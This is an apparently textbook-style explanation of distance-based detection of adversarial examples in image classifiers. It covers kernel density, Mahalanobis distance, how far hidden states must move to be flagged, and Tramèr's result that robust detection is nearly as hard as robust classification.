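Natural inputs always produce natural hidden states, so an input on the data manifold cannot have a hidden state off the activation manifold. That leaves three combinations:

| Input | Hidden state | Can distance at this layer reveal the attack? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Yes, if the displacement exceeds natural scatter | Attacks on CLIP's image encoder |
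| Off | On, or nearly on | No | A picture altered to match another picture's hidden state |
| On | On | No | A sheared or rotated letter that the network gets wrong |

If an adversarial example is on the manifold, a distance-based detector can reject it only by rejecting natural inputs as well. If only the hidden state looks natural, an earlier layer or the pixels may still reveal the attack. Jha, Jang and colleagues measured distance from an approximate manifold of the training inputs themselves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Data Manifolds*. Adversarial examples lay farther from it than natural inputs did, and the distance grew with the attack's confidence. But more confident attacks usually need larger perturbations, which would increase the distance anyway. For photographs, the approximation also has to be very accurate, because an autoencoder's reconstruction error can be many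 times the length of the perturbation.

The off-manifold hypothesis places the attacked input off the data manifold but leaves open where its hidden state lies. Melamed and colleagues' theorem about leftover weights shows how the hidden state could look natural. For CIFAR-10, the theorem covers at most eight hidden units. The data vary in more than enough directions to set eight values independently, so natural images might produce the same eight values as an attacked one. In a much wider layer, natural states fill only a small part of the space, and a perturbation is more likely to push the state out of that part.

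If adversarial examples are ordinary errors on the manifold, as on Gilmer and colleagues' spheres, both the input and its hidden state are natural, so distance cannot reveal the attack. If they instead work through imperceptible patterns that the network treats as real evidence for the wrong class, the hidden state should move towards that class's region. Late hidden states should then often look natural even if the image does not. In Gorton and Lewis's version, an attack slightly activates many unrelated features at once, which should produce an unnatural combination in the hidden state that a distance score might catch.

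### Density around the hidden state

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues assumed that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold and considered three places they might fall relative to the submanifold of the predicted class. Suppose an attack makes a network label an image of a cat "deer". The altered image might be far from the deer submanifold, near it and also near the boundary between the two classes, or near it but far from the boundary, for example in a pocket that the submanifold curves around.

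Their density score compares the input's state φ(x) in the last hidden layer, where they expected the submanifolds to be simpler than in pixel space, with the state φ(xᵢ) of every training image of the predicted class. It is the sum

K(x) = Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² ).

A training image at distance σ adds 0.37 to the sum, and one at distance 3σ adds only 0.0001, so the score depends on close neighbours. If σ is too small, the gaps between training images look empty, and if it is too large, the estimate smooths away the shape of the submanifold.

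A low sum reveals an altered cat only if it is far from every deer. To catch images near the boundary, Feinman and colleagues added a measure of uncertainty. They ran the network 50 times, switching off random units each time, and recorded how much the outputs varied. An image in a pocket far from the boundary could pass both tests, and they expected such images to be very hard to detect.

Combining the two scores gave a detector with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random legitimate one, so guessing gives 50%. The legitimate images included copies with random changes of the same size as the attacks, so the detector was not simply separating altered images from unaltered ones.

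Scoring density and uncertainty separately shows how the hidden states moved. When an iterative attack on CIFAR-10 stopped as soon as the label changed, its images had lower density than equally noisy copies in 77% of cases and higher uncertainty in 83%. When the same attack ran far past the boundary, density was lower in 99% of cases, but uncertainty was higher in only 4%. The network had become confident about hidden states with few natural neighbours, which is good evidence that these states had left the natural region.

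### Distance in units of natural spread

Kernel density weights displacement equally in every direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced it with the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to directions in which natural states vary little.

The method starts by averaging the hidden states of the training images in each class c to get a class mean μ_c. It then subtracts each state's own class mean and uses the remaining differences from all classes to estimate one shared covariance matrix Σ. For a new hidden state h, the squared distance is

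D²(h) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

If the state varies independently in each direction, the squared Mahalanobis distance is found by dividing each displacement by the natural standard deviation in that direction, squaring the results and adding them up. A displacement of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total where the standard deviation is 1, but 100 where it is 0.01. The score can therefore detect small movements off a flat activation manifold. On a curved manifold, the normal directions change from state to state and the shared covariance averages over them, so the score may miss such movements.

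Lee and colleagues justify the method by noting that if the hidden states for each class are normally distributed with the same covariance, the class probabilities take the same form as the output of an ordinary network's final layer. This makes the normal distribution plausible but doesn't prove it, because other distributions can give class probabilities of the same form. Their better evidence is that assigning each test image to the nearest class was about as accurate as the network.

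The full detector also changes each input slightly in the direction that reduces its distance, which Lee and colleagues found separates normal from abnormal inputs better. It measures the distance at several layers and learns from examples how much weight to give each layer. The table shows the AUROC for a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, first for detectors trained on the attack they had to detect (upper half), then for detectors trained only on the one-step attack (lower half).

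| Score | One-step attack | Iterative attack | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained on the same attack* | | | | |
| Kernel density and output confidence | 81.2% | 82.3% | 81.1% | 55.9% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 99.7% | 96.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.9% | 99.6% | 91.6% | 95.8% |
| *Trained on the one-step attack* | | | | |
| Kernel density and output confidence | 83.5% | 16.2% | 76.8% | 56.3% |
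| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 99.7% | 95.4% | 71.9% | 77.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.9% | 98.9% | 78.1% | 93.9% |

The 16.2% is far worse than guessing, so that detector ranked most attacked images as more natural than clean ones. It had probably learned to treat low confidence as a sign of attack, but an iterative attack that continues past the decision boundary makes the network more confident. Mahalanobis distance did much better, although its result for DeepFool fell by more than 13 points. These were strong results in 2018, but they cover only four fixed attacks on the networks of the time.

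In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the estimate of natural variation by giving each class its own covariance matrix, letting the matrices share some structure, and limiting the influence of outliers. As before, the score is the distance to the nearest class. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) under the same four kinds of attack, and on ImageNet images that an attacker had altered with a diffusion model.

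The new score matched or beat the older ones in simpler settings, such as one-step and iterative attacks on CIFAR-10, but it did worse than the 2018 method on CIFAR-100 under DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the worse result to unstable covariance estimates. This is plausible because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, too few to determine how a class varies in all directions of a 512-dimensional layer. A shared covariance can be estimated from all 50,000 images.

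They reduced the dimension with a random projection to make the estimates more stable, but this may have removed some of the signal. A random projection roughly preserves ordinary distances between states, but it mixes low-variance directions with high-variance ones. A displacement in a direction where natural states hardly vary may therefore no longer stand out after the projection.

Distance scores have also done worse on medical images than a test that adds noise to each image and checks how the model's output changes. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Mahalanobis distance was less accurate than this test on every radiology model and raised more false alarms.

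### How far a hidden state must move

We can calculate how much movement a distance score can miss in a layer with 512 dimensions, the width of the hidden layer in one of Lee and colleagues' experiments. We first whiten the layer's states, rotating and rescaling them so that natural variation has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If the states are normally distributed around their class mean, a natural state's squared distance from that mean is a sum of 512 squared standard normal variables, which has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 512) = 32. The 99th percentile is about 589, so a threshold there wrongly flags 1% of natural inputs.

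Now suppose an attack shifts a state by s standard deviations in one direction. On average, this adds s² to the squared distance. To bring a typical input to the threshold, the shift must satisfy

512 + s² = 589, so s ≈ 8.8.

The threshold catches a shift of nearly nine standard deviations only about half the time, even though a shift that large would be extraordinary in any single measurement. It catches a shift of five standard deviations about 6% of the time. A detector that measured only along the direction of the shift, with the same 1% false-alarm rate, would catch that smaller shift more than 99% of the time. The full distance also includes natural variation in the other directions, which masks the shift, as in the earlier example with 3,050 normal directions.

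The required shift depends on the number of dimensions:

| Dimensions of the layer | 99th percentile of squared distance | Shift that brings a typical input there |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.2 | 3.6 |
| 64 | 93.2 | 5.4 |
| 512 | 589.4 | 8.8 |
| 4,096 | 4,309.5 | 14.6 |

The size of the perturbation a layer can hide grows roughly as the fourth root of the layer's dimension, so a narrow layer hides less, but it also leaves fewer directions in which a state can be unnatural. The best layer depends on where the perturbation's effect is largest compared with natural variation. Lee and colleagues often got better results from early layers than from the last one, including on DeepFool attacks. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) starts from the opposite expectation, that compression mainly affects shallow layers while the adversarial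 signal is concentrated near the deep ones. Both may be right, because a perturbation can grow with depth while natural differences between images, or between classes, grow even faster.

The direction of an attack matters because whitening rescales some directions more than others. Suppose an attack moves the original hidden state by 0.1. If natural states have a standard deviation of 0.01 along that direction, the whitened shift is 10, and the squared distance of a typical input rises to 612, above the threshold. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the whitened shift is 1 and the squared distance rises only to 513. But small shifts in many directions can add up. Moving by 0.39 standard deviations in each of the 512 directions raises the average squared distance as much as moving by 8.8 standard deviations in one.

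A shift towards another class raises the average score only up to the halfway point between the two class means, then lowers it, because the score uses the nearest mean. If the means are 12 standard deviations apart, a shift to the halfway point is 6 standard deviations, and the squared distance to either mean averages 548. A shift that changes the predicted class therefore need not make the state look unusual. If the means were 30 standard deviations apart, the average would reach 737 at the halfway point, and the detector would flag nearly every state there.

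All of this assumes that new natural inputs vary as much as the training images did, but a network's states often vary more for new images than for those it was trained on. If the states of new images scatter 10% more widely in every direction, their squared distances average 620, and a threshold of 589 flags about 78% of them. The threshold must therefore be set on natural images that were not used to train the network or fit the detector.

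### Do adversarial errors carry a mark?

Gilmer and colleagues infer that nothing about an adversarial example reveals tampering, because an inequality places most points on their spheres close to an error. The same inequality also places errors close to correctly classified points. If a network misclassifies 1% of the inner sphere in 500 dimensions, the average distance from an error to the nearest correctly classified point is at most about 0.015. So nearly every error looks like the result of a small perturbation, even if nobody tampered with it.

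A Mahalanobis score on the inputs would not distinguish misclassified points on the inner sphere from correctly classified ones. The sphere has its mean at the centre and a variance of 1/500 in every direction, so every point on it has a squared distance of exactly 500.

However, this conclusion is about detecting tampering, and a detector might still recognize errors. In the earlier example of wrong coefficients that cancel, every error on the inner sphere has more than five-sixths of its squared length in the coordinates with the larger coefficient. Natural points have about half there, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so every error is more than ten standard deviations from the natural mean. A detector that measured this share could reject every error and almost no natural points, without having to distinguish an attacker's errors from others. But its designers would have to know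 which coefficients were wrong, and anyone who knew that could correct the network.

The inference depends on the spheres in two further ways. First, Gilmer and colleagues' attack never left the manifold, whereas ordinary attacks on images may move in thousands of directions that natural images hardly use. Even on the spheres, a detector that measured distance from the centre would catch any attack that changed it, because natural points lie exactly on the surface. Second, the inequality requires data that spread evenly in all directions, and Gilmer and colleagues' own test on MNIST showed that digits do not. They thought a similar result might hold for normal distributions with large variance in enough directions, but left open whether their conclusion applies to real images.

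### From a detector to a classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved a more general limit on detection that requires no assumption about manifolds. He showed that a detector robust to perturbations of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to perturbations of size ε/2.

The detector in the proof either labels an input or rejects it. It is robust for a natural input x if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every other point within ε of x. If the detector labels an input x̂, the new classifier returns that label. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that point's label.

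Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. The search must find an accepted point, because x itself is within range. Whatever point x′ it finds satisfies

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The detector never gives a wrong label within ε of x, so the label of x′ is correct. In the same way, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid message.

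Tramèr also proved the converse. Given a classifier that is robust to perturbations of size ε/2, rejecting every input that has a differently labelled point within ε/2 produces a detector that is robust at size ε. However, the detector's accuracy on natural inputs may fall to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

The theorem does not give a practical classifier or rule out a practical detector, because its construction searches every point around an input, which is intractable for a neural network. Tramèr argues that we should still be as sceptical of claims of robust detection as of claims of robust classification. The construction needs no extra training data, and data seem to limit robust classifiers more than computation does. Nobody knows how to use unlimited computation to make today's classifiers much more robust.

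Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied that a classifier far more robust than any known in 2021 was possible. The table lists three of the 14, with the accuracy that each paper's results imply if they hold against every attack of the stated size.

| Detector | Dataset | Attack size | Implied accuracy | Best classifier at half that size, 2021 |
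|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density, Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance, Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, Ma and colleagues | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |

The figure for Mahalanobis distance implies 81% accuracy under attacks of size 10/255, which would still be remarkable in 2026. One of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks reaches 71% under smaller attacks of size 8/255. Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, which can be much easier to detect than the worst possible attack. Distance-based detectors have often failed against attackers who account for them.

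Certified results, which hold against every attack within a size limit, closely match the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, one certified detector achieved 37% accuracy at a limit of 8/255, and a certified classifier achieved 39% at half that limit, 4/255.

The reduction also connects the detectability claim with the cause claim. Suppose a detector accepted only inputs near the data manifold and caught every attack up to size ε. If an attack changed an image by at most ε/2, replacing the attacked image with any accepted image within ε/2 of it would restore the correct label. A perfect distance detector could therefore also perfectly purify images after these smaller attacks, though the method would be impractical. An on-manifold adversarial example within ε of a natural image makes this impossible for that image, unless the detector rejects the example and thus rejects a natural input.

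### Unusual but harmless inputs

Even a perfect measure of distance from the manifold would not show whether an input was an attack. Lee and colleagues designed their score to find any abnormal input, and their results show how little it distinguishes one kind from another. They tuned a detector for a CIFAR-10 network using only natural images and one-step attacks, and set its threshold to accept 95% of natural CIFAR-10 images. It rejected 76% of photographed house numbers, 96% of images from a reduced version of ImageNet and 98% of pictures of scenes such as bedrooms. None of these images is an attack, though rejecting them is useful because the network has no correct label for most of them.

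Ordinary processing is a harder problem because it leaves the true label unchanged. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* tested detectors for generated faces and reports that JPEG compression and adversarial perturbations shifted the detectors' output probabilities in indistinguishable ways. The paper therefore next measured Mahalanobis distance, with compressed real photographs as a comparison. Without this comparison, an attack detector trained only on clean images and attacks might learn to recognise compression.

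A detector that flags only large distances can miss unusual inputs, because some have smaller distances than natural inputs do. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tests Mahalanobis distance on altered recordings of brain activity. It worked comparatively well when the alteration changed the sampling rate, shuffled the channels or changed the reference electrode, but it did consistently worse than guessing when a filter removed slow fluctuations. One possible reason is that removing part of a signal pulls its hidden state towards the class mean. In the 512-dimensional example, shrinking every deviation by 10% lowers the average squared distance from 512 to 415, about three standard deviations below normal.

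False alarms can also far outnumber detected attacks when attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of natural inputs. Out of every 10,000 inputs, it flags on average about 100 natural inputs and slightly less than one attack.
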